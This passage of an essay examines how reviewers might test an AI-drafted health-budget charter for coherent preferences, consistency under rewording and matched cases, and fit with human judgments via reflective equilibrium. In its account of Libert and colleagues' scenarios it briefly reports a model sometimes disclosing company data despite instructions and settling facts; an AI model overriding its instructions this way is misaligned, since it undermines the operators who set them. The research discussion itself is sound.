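Consistency also seems harder when models have to give amounts instead of choosing between two options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences, such as how much she would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the judgments, which contained large and persistent inconsistencies. The charter will need such amounts as soon as someone asks how much the ministry should pay for a life-year.

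### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

The finding that larger models have more coherent preferences remains contested, mainly because of one set of experiments. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a hospice with adequate nursing to a new car park should also prefer a hospice with excellent nursing to the car park.

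They began with outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues had used. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven steps. People revised the faulty ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. This left 100 ladders. The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options half the time. They did this with 16 model configurations, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two.

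For each ladder and each fixed statement, the seven win rates form a curve, and a coherent model's curve should never fall as the outcome improves:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity. On average, 59.5% of the curves passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across configurations. When the models saw two steps together, they identified the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures arose when they compared the steps with something else.

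The table gives the share of curves that passed for the six models tested both ways.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially the GPT-5.4 models. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

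The conflict between these results and those of Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. A curve can fall at any of six steps, and a single fall fails it. If every step had the same independent chance of a fall, a chance of about 8% would produce a pass rate of 59.5%. A fall also needn't involve a cycle. A model that picks the hospice over the car park in 90% of trials at step four and 80% at step five fails, although it favours the hospice both times. And the steps of a ladder are close together, while two outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far enough apart to make consistency easy. The charter's difficult verdicts will be about treatments of nearly equal merit, so the ladder results are probably the better guide to how often a drafting system would be inconsistent.

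The pass rates are hard to compare between models, though, because a flat curve passes. A model that chose the car park over all seven versions of the hospice would pass, because its win rate would stay at zero. A flat curve is sometimes right, since no improvement to a car park should make it beat a hospice. But a model can also get a high pass rate by ignoring the differences between steps. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but it also had the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend (58%), and its average curve was notably flat.

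The lowest score has the opposite explanation. It comes from a version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and the researchers read its preferences directly from the probabilities it gave to each answer. These probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip makes a curve fail. A rising line fitted this model's curves about as well as it fitted any other model's. Without this model, the average pass rate is 62.8% and the lowest is 25.3%.

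Religion and personal freedom were among the weakest subjects. With reasoning off, their average pass rates were 40% and 38%, compared with 68% for "life and species". Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That may be right, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so a few badly written steps could have produced the same result.

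### The moral assumption in a ladder

Unlike a search for cycles, which is a purely formal check, a ladder has moral content because someone has to decide which direction is better. The instructions for writing the ladders stated that a rational agent should always prefer each step to the one before it. Few people would object to this for hospice nursing, but 29 of the 100 ladders were about US politics and policy, where people often disagree about which direction is better. A model might rate the strongest version of a policy as too extreme and prefer a moderate one. GPT-5.5 approved the order, but this shows only that one model's ranking matches it.

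Ajayi and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the tested models shared the researchers' ranking. When a model ranks step five above step four, researchers can check its later choices against that ranking instead of their own. Suppose it mostly picks step four over the car park and the car park over step five. Those three preferences form a cycle, whatever anyone thinks about hospices. Reviewers of the charter could likewise ask the drafting system to rank the versions of a programme first, then build each ladder from its answer. This would remove most of the moral content from the check, but the check would no longer detect a system that ranks the whole ladder in reverse.

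### Options that nobody can rank

All of these tests force the system to choose, but some philosophers think a reasonable chooser would sometimes have no preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better.

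This differs from indifference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains the difference with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the owner were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal sums of money would. But she may still have no preference. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. The charter could easily contain one. A ministry that can't decide between a hospice for dying children and a programme that restores old people's sight would still be undecided if the hospice had one more bed.

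A system with such gaps could fail both of the tests above without making a mistake. If it can't rank (4, 2) against (2, 4), it may pick one under the first budget and the other under the second, and violate GARP. On a ladder, a small improvement wouldn't make the options comparable, so its choices could switch back and forth arbitrarily from step to step. This might explain some of the poor results on religion and personal freedom, where the values are hard to measure on one scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing a fully rational person to choose between incomparable options can make her look irrational. The argument in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) implies that a record of choices can't show whether a preference lay behind them, because it would look the same either way.

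Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of emerging completeness. But their prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so the result could equally mean that larger models choose more firmly when forced to.

### Whether a gap is a mistake

Gustafsson defends completeness with another money pump. Suppose the ministry has funded the hospice and can't rank it against the sight programme. It accepts an offer to switch to the sight programme, which seems permissible, since that programme is no worse. Later it accepts an offer to switch back to a hospice with one bed fewer, which it also can't rank against the sight programme, and so ends up with a smaller hospice than the one it first funded.

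Gustafsson acknowledges that nothing forced the ministry to accept either offer. Thornley answers that the ministry only needs a policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the smaller hospice after giving up the full-sized one. He argues that a chooser who knows which offers are coming, thinks ahead and has transitive preferences can always follow this policy without acting against any of those preferences. Gustafsson objects to such rules because they let options that are no longer available influence present choices. On this view, the loss of the full-sized hospice is a sunk cost.

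That objection has some force for a person deciding alone, but less for a public body, which keeps records of what it has rejected and has to explain itself to the people who lost out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Thornley, and add that many decision theorists don't consider completeness a requirement of rationality. They require only that someone could fill the gaps without contradiction.

The ministry can follow the policy only by remembering earlier choices, so reviewers who request each verdict in a new session would find apparent contradictions that the system might avoid in use. They could repeat the failed comparisons in one session, with the earlier choices visible, to see which contradictions remain.

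### Weaker axioms

Andrews recognizes that the choice of axioms matters and gives examples of weaker systems for handling uncertainty. Standard expected utility theory requires a single set of probabilities, so it rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, such as favouring a drug that works half the time over a new one whose success rate nobody knows. In one weaker theory, the chooser considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probabilities least favourable to it. Economists can now test finite sets of choices against theories of this kind, and Dembo and colleagues have done so with people's investment decisions. When Andrews wrote, nobody seemed to have run even the standard version of such a test on a language model.

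These theories don't answer the objection about incomparable values, because they still rank every pair of options. To answer it, reviewers would need a theory that gives up completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several candidates, including one in which utilities are ranges instead of single numbers. The system would then prefer one option to another only if the first option's whole range were above the second's. If the hospice got 40 to 70 and the sight programme 50 to 60, the system would prefer neither, because the ranges overlap. One more bed might raise the hospice to 41 to 71, but the ranges would still overlap. Preferences of this kind can leave some pairs unranked but can't form a cycle, so reviewers could let the system answer "neither" and still treat every cycle as an error.

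A system that gave every programme a range of 0 to 100 would never contradict itself, so reviewers would have to count gaps as well as cycles. They would treat the gaps like refusals and ask the system to explain them. To separate real gaps from ties, they could also apply the dollar test to each "neither" by improving one option slightly and asking again.

The minister should also be suspicious of a charter that ranks every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI system with a complete ranking might push people towards one outcome before they have formed any preference about it. If the charter ranks the hospice above the sight programme, the minister should ask what the ranking is based on, because careful people who have thought about the same choice may have found no basis for ranking one above the other.

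## Asking the same moral question in other words and in matched cases

A system can rank programmes coherently and still judge a single case inconsistently. Suppose the ministry asks whether to fund a dialysis unit, and the system says yes. In the paraphrase test, that verdict should stay the same when reviewers reword the question, reorder the options, or reverse the question ("Should the ministry reject the unit?"). In the matched-case test, reviewers instead change a fact, such as a patient's nationality.

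### Subtracting random variation

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a system may answer the identical question differently on two occasions. If it says yes with probability $p$, two runs disagree when one says yes and the other says no, which happens at a rate of

$$2p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is 18%. A reviewer who rewords such questions and sees 18% of the verdicts change has learned nothing about the effect of wording, because repeating the questions word for word would have changed just as many.

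Only the excess over this rate counts. If the system says yes to one wording with probability $p_1$ and to another with probability $p_2$, its answers to the two wordings disagree at a rate of $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Subtracting the average rate at which each wording disagrees with itself leaves exactly

$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

Suppose a model answers yes to one wording of a question with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.6. Its answers to the two wordings will differ 42% of the time. Two runs of the same wording will also differ, 18% of the time for the first wording and 48% for the second, or 33% on average. The difference between 42% and 33% is 9 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between the probabilities. Reviewers therefore have to run each wording several times, because a single answer to each can't separate the effect of the wording from chance.

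Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, use a version that works for any number of wordings. They take the variance $s^2$ of the yes-rates across wordings and subtract the variance that chance alone would produce, where $\bar p$ is the average yes-rate and $n$ the number of runs per wording:

$$s^2 - \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}$$

Suppose five wordings of the dialysis question get yes-rates of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, from 100 runs each. The variance of these rates is 0.0063, and chance accounts for 0.0013 of it. The remaining 0.0050 comes from the wording, and is equivalent to a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

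### Whether verdicts survive rewording

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) applied the reasoning of Fluri and colleagues to moral questions. It tested 11 models on 50,000 questions covering 10,000 scenarios. Another model wrote down the rule of thumb behind each answer, and the researchers scored how similar the rules were across paraphrases. The best score was 0.681, where higher means more consistent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4. However, the score relies on a language model to measure similarity, so it may be too low when two rules agree in substance but are worded differently.

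Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reported more encouraging results in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that large models were about as consistent as the 165 people they tested, or more so. Like people, models trained to chat were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five frontier models with their reasoning mode off or minimal, and then with it on. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten paraphrased scenarios. Madur concluded that frontier models are much more robust to paraphrase than earlier research would have predicted. But ten pairs are very few, and a model that fails on a quarter of all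 pairs would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

Libert and colleagues got far worse results from nine frontier models. They gave each model a job with instructions, a scripted history and one decision to make. In one scenario, an environmental-monitoring agent has found a chemical leak and must either intervene or wait for the legal review that its instructions require. In another, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. For eight of the nine models, changing the wording moved the rate of choosing a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one combination of scenario and seriousness. The largest shift was 99 points.

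The model with the 99-point shift was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had passed all ten of Madur's pairs in instant mode and nine in thinking mode. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Madur's 100 scenarios were short, and many came from well-known philosophical examples that were almost certainly in the models' training data. Libert and colleagues used only three scenarios and report each model's worst case, but chance can't produce a 99-point shift with 100 runs per wording. They also found that a model's score on one scenario didn't predict its score on another. For example, Llama 3.3 got a perfect overall score on the chemical leak and 0.36 on a scenario about disclosing a company's data policy.

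The charter could raise both kinds of question. Asking whether to fund a particular drug before a particular operation resembles Madur's scenarios. If the ministry later lets the system run the budget, reading case files and approving payments, the system's situation will be closer to that of the agents Libert and colleagues tested.

### When a rewording changes more than words

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had a model alter each story, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. When the models judged the unaltered story three times, the three verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases, so the researchers put most of the effect of the edits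 down to noise.

That comparison makes the models look too consistent. The 8.3% is the share of cases in which three runs weren't unanimous, while the 7.5% is how often one new run departed from the majority of three. With only two possible verdicts, noise alone would make the second figure between one third and two thirds of the first, or about 3% to 5.5%. This is a rough guide because there were five possible verdicts, but trivial edits probably did change a small share of verdicts. GPT-4.1's results show the excess without any correction, since the edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts and its three runs differed in only 3.9% of cases.

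Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, which is well beyond noise. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the core moral conflict. Some of the changed verdicts may still be reasonable, because a first-person narrator has an interest in looking good and a careful judge might discount the account. Another version replaced the forum's customary question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?", and a person can be at fault without being an asshole.

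Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered stories. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, which contained more close calls than the full set. But reviewers who ask for the charter's verdicts in only one answer format would miss such effects.

### Yes/no reversals

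Reversing the question seems like the simplest test. A system that approves of the dialysis unit should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?". Suppose it endorses the unit 70% of the time when "yes" means endorsing it and 40% of the time when "no" means endorsing it. The difference of 30 percentage points is its bias towards answering "yes", and the average, 55%, is its support for the unit with that bias removed.

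Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows that this contrast combines several effects. Answering "yes" means using a particular word, often choosing the option printed first, and affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these effects by printing "no" first in half the questions, and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and swapping the labels' meanings. Huang tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations on 20 moral dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials in total, and found at least one of these biases in every configuration.

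Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a contrast of −0.91, close to the maximum magnitude of 1, because it tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. About −0.70 of this came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a contrast of −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary reversal test. With neutral labels, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In the yes/no format, a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled this.

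These biases were strongest on dilemmas where the model had no firm view and nearly disappeared where it had one. Almost any system would therefore look robust on easy cases, so reviewers should concentrate on the charter's closest decisions.

Huang also found a better way to ask, which was to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have two judge models separately record what each model had decided. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored and never recorded opposite decisions. This works only if the question asks for a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a story with no instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, and two people classifying a sample of the replies agreed on only 66% of them.

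### How much people change their verdicts

People fail these tests as well. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants were asked to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, only 22% did.

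That effect was unusually large. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total, on how people judge the same moral choice when it is described in positive or negative terms. In experiments that showed each description to a different group, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that find an effect. If half of people approve of an option, averaged across the two descriptions, a difference of 0.50 means that roughly 40% approve under one description and 60% under the other, while 0.22 means about 45% and 55%.

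Philosophers disagree about how much framing effects matter. Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that he underestimates the effects, and that even effects as small as he claims would be a problem. If two groups given different wordings differ by ten percentage points, more than 10% of people may be sensitive to the wording, because switches in opposite directions could cancel out.

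For the same reason, reviewers can't compare these figures with the share of verdicts that a model changes to decide which is more consistent. Direct comparisons of models and people have produced conflicting results. Moore and colleagues found that large models were about as consistent as people. But a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, which Lee, Song and colleagues describe in *OMIT the Action* (2026), found that models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did. The 2025 study used only 13 pairs of scenarios.

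Framing also affects the people who review the verdicts. A minister who reads that the charter saves 200 patients may approve of a verdict that she would reject if she read that it lets 400 die. Showing her both descriptions would at least make her notice that the wording affects her judgment.

### What a pass on rewording is worth

Frontier models seem to pass the simplest rewording tests, though results vary by test. As passing becomes normal, it becomes less useful for choosing between proposals. Suppose a reviewer thinks a charter is as likely to be good as bad, and that 99% of good charters would pass a test. A pass raises the probability that the charter is good from 50% to 62% if 60% of bad charters would also pass, but only to 51% if 95% of them would.

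A system capable of drafting a national health charter will probably recognize that two short questions mean the same thing, whatever its values. A failure would be more surprising than it once was, and still worth investigating. But reviewers choosing between two charters will need harder tests, such as close calls, long case files, and neutral labels in place of "yes" and "no".

### Universalizability and matched cases

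The matched-case test has its philosophical root in a principle that the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare called universalizability. Under this principle, anyone who judges an act wrong must also judge wrong any act exactly like it in its general features, whoever is involved. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines a man who wants his debtor jailed but owes money to someone else on the same terms. If he thinks he ought to jail his debtor for not paying, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to jail him.

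Hare regarded this requirement as part of the logic of the word "ought", so it doesn't depend on any particular view of what is good. For that reason it rules out very little. It forbids treating two people differently merely because they are different people, but it doesn't determine which of their general features may justify different treatment. Hare recognized that even a fanatic can satisfy it if he is willing to suffer under his own rule.

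Reviewers can find the limits of this reasoning by changing three facts about a patient in the health-budget charter, starting with the name. If changing "Anna Berg" to "Fatima Hassan" lowers the patient's priority by more than random variation would explain, the charter has failed, because nothing in its principles makes a name relevant. A name may hint at ethnicity, age or class, but lowering someone's priority because of such hints is the error the test is meant to find.

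Next they change her nationality. The charter's first principle counts every life-year equally, which suggests that the verdict should stay the same. Yet many governments reserve publicly funded treatment for residents or citizens, and "citizen of the country that pays" is the kind of general feature Hare allows. If the verdict changes, the reviewers should ask the system which eligibility rule it applied and check whether it applies that rule to everyone.

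Finally, they change her age from 30 to 70. They specify that the treatment will add ten good years at either age, so that life-years don't affect the comparison. The first principle then gives no reason to prefer either patient. The second, which favours the worst-off, might favour the younger one, because someone who dies at 30 has had much less life than someone who dies at 70. Health economists call this the fair innings argument. Others consider it discrimination against old people. A reviewer who marks the verdict as an error, whether or not it changed, has taken a side in that dispute.

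### Verdicts that ought to change

A system that funds every patient would pass all three tests, so reviewers also need pairs of cases where the verdict should change. The bail experiment tested small changes in one direction, with the requirement that a worse record must never help a suspect. Libert and colleagues went further by adding facts that settled the dilemma. In their data-policy scenario, a customer asks what data a financial company collects, and the agent has been instructed to give a link to the policy instead of an answer. In one version, the legal team then reports errors in the agent's internal documents, and the customer says he would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes still chose to give the details. Across all versions of this scenario with added facts, it chose the right option only about 71% of the time.

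In the unsettled version, the same model had chosen to disclose almost every time. GPT-5.4 always chose correctly when the added facts settled the matter, but its verdicts were unstable when they didn't. Reviewers who test only for stability would prefer the first model, even though it sometimes ignores a good reason to change its verdict.

Madur's matched cases were three versions of each of ten scenarios, varying features such as a person's race, religion, age or criminal record. In instant mode, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on one to three of the ten scenarios. In thinking mode, all five were inconsistent on one. These results look worse than the paraphrase results, which may be partly because three versions offer more chances to disagree than two. If each answer had the same small chance of deviating at random, a set of three would be inconsistent about one and a half times as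 often as a pair.

These results also count every change of verdict as inconsistency, whether or not the change was justified. That is fair when the cases differ in race, but a criminal record may well be relevant to some decisions, such as whether to hire someone as a prison guard, and age may be relevant to others.

### Not starting and stopping

Omission bias raises the same difficulty. In one of the 218 pairs of scenarios that Lee and colleagues used, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In one version the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model is asked whether the driver should tell him to go ahead. In the other the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model is asked whether the driver should stop him. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, a pattern Lee and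 colleagues count as omission bias.

The rate ranged from 6% to 55% across the eight models in their main test. The larger model had the lower rate in each of the three families they compared. They chose scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary cases. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6% and 25%.

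Some of this inconsistency could be chance. A model that picked yes or no at random, with equal probability, would say yes to both questions as often as it said no to both. Gemma-3-12B said no to both in 55% of pairs and yes to both in only 1%, so it clearly favours no. Grok 4.3 said no to both in 12% and yes to both in 15%, which shows inconsistency but no preference for inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias of the original eight models, but it said yes to both in 23% of pairs.

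Telling the models to state a moral principle before answering reduced the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 21%, and asking them to think step by step reduced it to 14%. Consistency improved less, because the models also said yes to both questions more often. The share of pairs with consistent verdicts rose from 64% to 68% when the models stated a principle and to 72% when they thought step by step. Asking them to imagine the reverse situation raised omission bias to 57%.

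Reviewers would have to decide whether such a pattern is an error before counting it against the charter. Suppose that, under the charter, the ministry wouldn't start a home-care programme but also wouldn't cancel the same programme if it were due to open next week. Patients may have made plans around it by then, which gives the ministry a new reason to go ahead. Reviewers could remove that reason by stipulating that nobody has heard of the programme. Many philosophers would still say that taking help away is worse than failing to provide it, and a charter based on their view would fail the test without contradicting itself.

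### Who decides which differences matter

Someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant, so reviewers still need to know part of the answer, even though the consistency check was supposed to work without it.

One response is to test only differences that everyone agrees are irrelevant. McDonald and colleagues defend their use of framing effects this way, since both sides in their debate accept that redescribing an outcome doesn't change what is right. This keeps false alarms rare, but it leaves reviewers with hardly anything to test except names. The hardest questions about the charter concern age, nationality and responsibility for one's own illness. Agreement can also be mistaken, since reviewers two centuries ago would have agreed that a patient's race or sex was a good reason to treat her differently.

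Reviewers could instead have the system set the standard, as they could with the ladders of better and worse outcomes. Before giving any verdicts, the system would have to list every feature that is allowed to affect a patient's priority, and a program would then vary all the others. If changing a patient's postcode changes the verdict and postcode isn't on the list, the system has broken its own rule, even if reviewers disagree about whether postcode should matter.

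The system could still pass by listing too much. For example, it could give lower priority to patients from certain postcodes, as long as it listed postcode and applied the rule to everyone who lived there. Hare's principle would also allow this rule if the system described the areas in general terms, such as by their average income. Someone would still have to decide whether average income belongs on the list. That is also a moral judgment, but the minister can make it once and in public, instead of leaving it to whoever writes the test cases.

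## Reflective equilibrium as a measure of fit with human judgments

Anyone deciding which features of a patient may affect her priority has to start from moral judgments that people already hold. The last of the four checks compares the whole charter with such judgments. It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method many moral philosophers use to develop their own views by adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) takes the method's popularity as a sign that it suits the way many philosophers are already inclined to work.

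### Considered judgments and background theories

The philosopher John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he counted only "considered" judgments, made by people who are well informed and calm enough to think, and who have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. For the charter, this would exclude a father's view on the drug his daughter needs.

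Rawls also left out judgments people make hesitantly, which is more questionable. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty. He isn't confident about either, so the filter would remove the judgments that might have changed his mind.

People can adjust either the principle or the judgment when the two conflict. Suppose most people judge that the hospital with only one treatment shouldn't refuse patient B because of his disability, but patient A would get the treatment under the life-years principle. People can add an exception to the principle, or decide that the principle is right and change their minds about patient B.

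In narrow reflective equilibrium, people look for principles that match their starting judgments and correct only small irregularities. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which they also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may give up any judgment they started with. As Brophy (2025) explains in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Norman Daniels developed the wide version in 1979 by adding what he called background theories to the judgments and principles. These theories come from outside the immediate dispute, for example from psychology, economics or a general account of what a person is.

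Background theories can count against a judgment even when it fits the principles. Suppose people think that life with a certain disability is hardly worth living, and a charter gives little weight to years lived with it. The judgment and the principle fit, but if psychologists found that people with the disability are about as satisfied with their lives as anyone else, the finding would count against both.

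Daniels required background theories to have support beyond the judgments that already support the principles. Suppose the drafting system defends its third principle, that disability is never a reason to refuse treatment, with the theory that years lived with a disability are as valuable as other years. If its only evidence for the theory is that refusing disabled patients seems wrong, the theory adds no support, because that judgment already supported the principle. Evidence about how disabled people's lives go would provide independent support.

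Nobody can fully reach wide reflective equilibrium, because people would have to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and he compared his own theory with only a few rivals.

### A formula for fit

Critics have long complained that the method is too vague to settle anything. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, responded with a formal model that a computer can run. It uses a fixed list of statements, each of which a person can accept, deny or leave open, and a record of which statements follow from which. The statements she accepts are her commitments. Her theory is a set of principles from the same list. The model scores the two together:

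$$Z = \alpha_A \cdot \text{account} + \alpha_S \cdot \text{systematicity} + \alpha_F \cdot \text{faithfulness}$$

The three weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues used 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Account measures how well the principles match the commitments. If there are $N$ statements on the list, it is

$$\text{account} = 1 - \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^2$$

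where $D$ goes up by 1 for each commitment that the principles contradict or fail to imply, and by 0.3 for each thing they imply that the person hasn't accepted.

Systematicity rewards a few principles that settle many questions. With $m$ principles that together imply $c$ statements, including themselves, it is

$$\text{systematicity} = 1 - \left(\frac{m-1}{c}\right)^2$$

Faithfulness has the same form as account, but it compares the person's present commitments with the ones she started with. Here $D$ goes up by 1 for each starting commitment that she now denies or has dropped, and new commitments add nothing to it.

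Reviewers can score a value proposal by treating its principles as the theory, everything it asserts as the commitments, and people's considered judgments as the starting point. This differs in one respect from the model of Beisbart and colleagues, in which a person revises her own views, because here the starting judgments belong to the public and the revised ones to an AI system.

### Two charters and two winners

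Suppose the drafting system offers two versions of the health-budget charter. The short version has one principle, which is that the patient who would gain more life-years always gets the treatment. The long version has three:

1. If a disability explains why one patient would gain less, the hospital draws lots.
2. If one patient is much worse off than the other, she goes first.
3. In all other cases, life-years decide.

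The reviewers test the long and short charters on six cases, each with one treatment and two patients. Two cases are ordinary, two involve a disability, and in the other two the patient who is much worse off would gain fewer years. The public's considered judgments match the long charter in all six cases and the short charter only in the two ordinary ones.

The list therefore has six verdicts and four principles, ten statements in all. Each charter's principles settle all ten, and each charter accepts everything that follows from its principles, so both get a perfect score for account. The short charter departs from four of the public's judgments, so its faithfulness is $1-(4/10)^2 = 0.84$. The long charter has two extra principles, so its systematicity is $1-(2/10)^2 = 0.96$.

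| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Total with weights 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short charter | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | **0.984** | 0.968 |
| Long charter | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.978 | **0.982** |

The short charter wins with the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used, but the long one wins if a tenth of the total weight moves from systematicity to faithfulness. In fact, if the weight on account stays at 0.35, the long charter wins whenever the weight on faithfulness is above 0.13.

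Philosophers haven't agreed on the right weights. Beisbart and colleagues mention three options: the method itself requires particular weights, the weights depend on the topic, or each person may choose her own. They note that the last option would make the method look quite arbitrary. That option would be even worse in a public review, because officials could pick the charter they wanted and then find weights to justify it. The minister should at least fix the weights before anyone sees the scores.

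She should also fix the cases in advance. If the reviewers add six more cases, two of each kind, the list grows to 16 statements and the short charter departs from eight of the public's judgments, so its faithfulness falls to 0.75. The long charter's systematicity rises to 0.984 because its three principles now settle more questions. With the original weights, the long charter wins by 0.991 to 0.975, although neither charter has changed.

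The formula does penalize flattery that contradicts the system's own principles. Suppose the system keeps the short charter's single principle but gives the popular verdict in all six cases. Faithfulness rises to 1, but four verdicts now contradict the principle, so account falls to 0.84 and the total to 0.944.

Scoring a finished charter in this way requires only counting, once someone has decided which verdicts follow from which principles. That step can go wrong, as it did when researchers translated moral answers into logic. Finding the best possible charter is much harder. With ten statements to accept, deny or leave open, there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations of commitments to compare. With 300 there are about $10^{143}$, so reviewers could compare the proposals they have but couldn't tell how far the winner is from the best possible charter.

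### Errors and improvements look alike

Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for rewarding faithfulness to people's starting judgments, both taken from Baumberger and Brun's *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*. First, those judgments have some credibility of their own. Second, they determine the subject, so a charter that rejected every ordinary judgment about health care would hardly answer the question people had asked. But a charter that is better than current human morality must reject some of those judgments, and the score falls by the same amount whether the rejected judgment is true or a prejudice.

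Suppose people's considered judgments about yes-or-no cases are right 90% of the time. A perfect charter would then agree with them in 90% of cases. A system that had only learned to predict what people think would agree in 100%, so it would score higher on fit than the perfect charter even though 10% of its verdicts were wrong. A score of 90% also doesn't identify the perfect charter, because another charter could get the same score by copying all of people's mistakes and departing from them only where they were right. That charter would be right only 80% of the time.

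Looking at individual disagreements doesn't solve this. If people are right with probability $h$ and the charter with probability $s$, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that the charter is the one that's right when they disagree is

$$\frac{s(1-h)}{s(1-h) + h(1-s)}$$

If $h$ is 0.9, a charter that is right 99% of the time would be right in about 92% of its disagreements with people, while one that is right 70% of the time would be right in about 21%. So a reviewer can't interpret a disagreement without some idea of how reliable the charter is, which is what she wanted to learn from the check.

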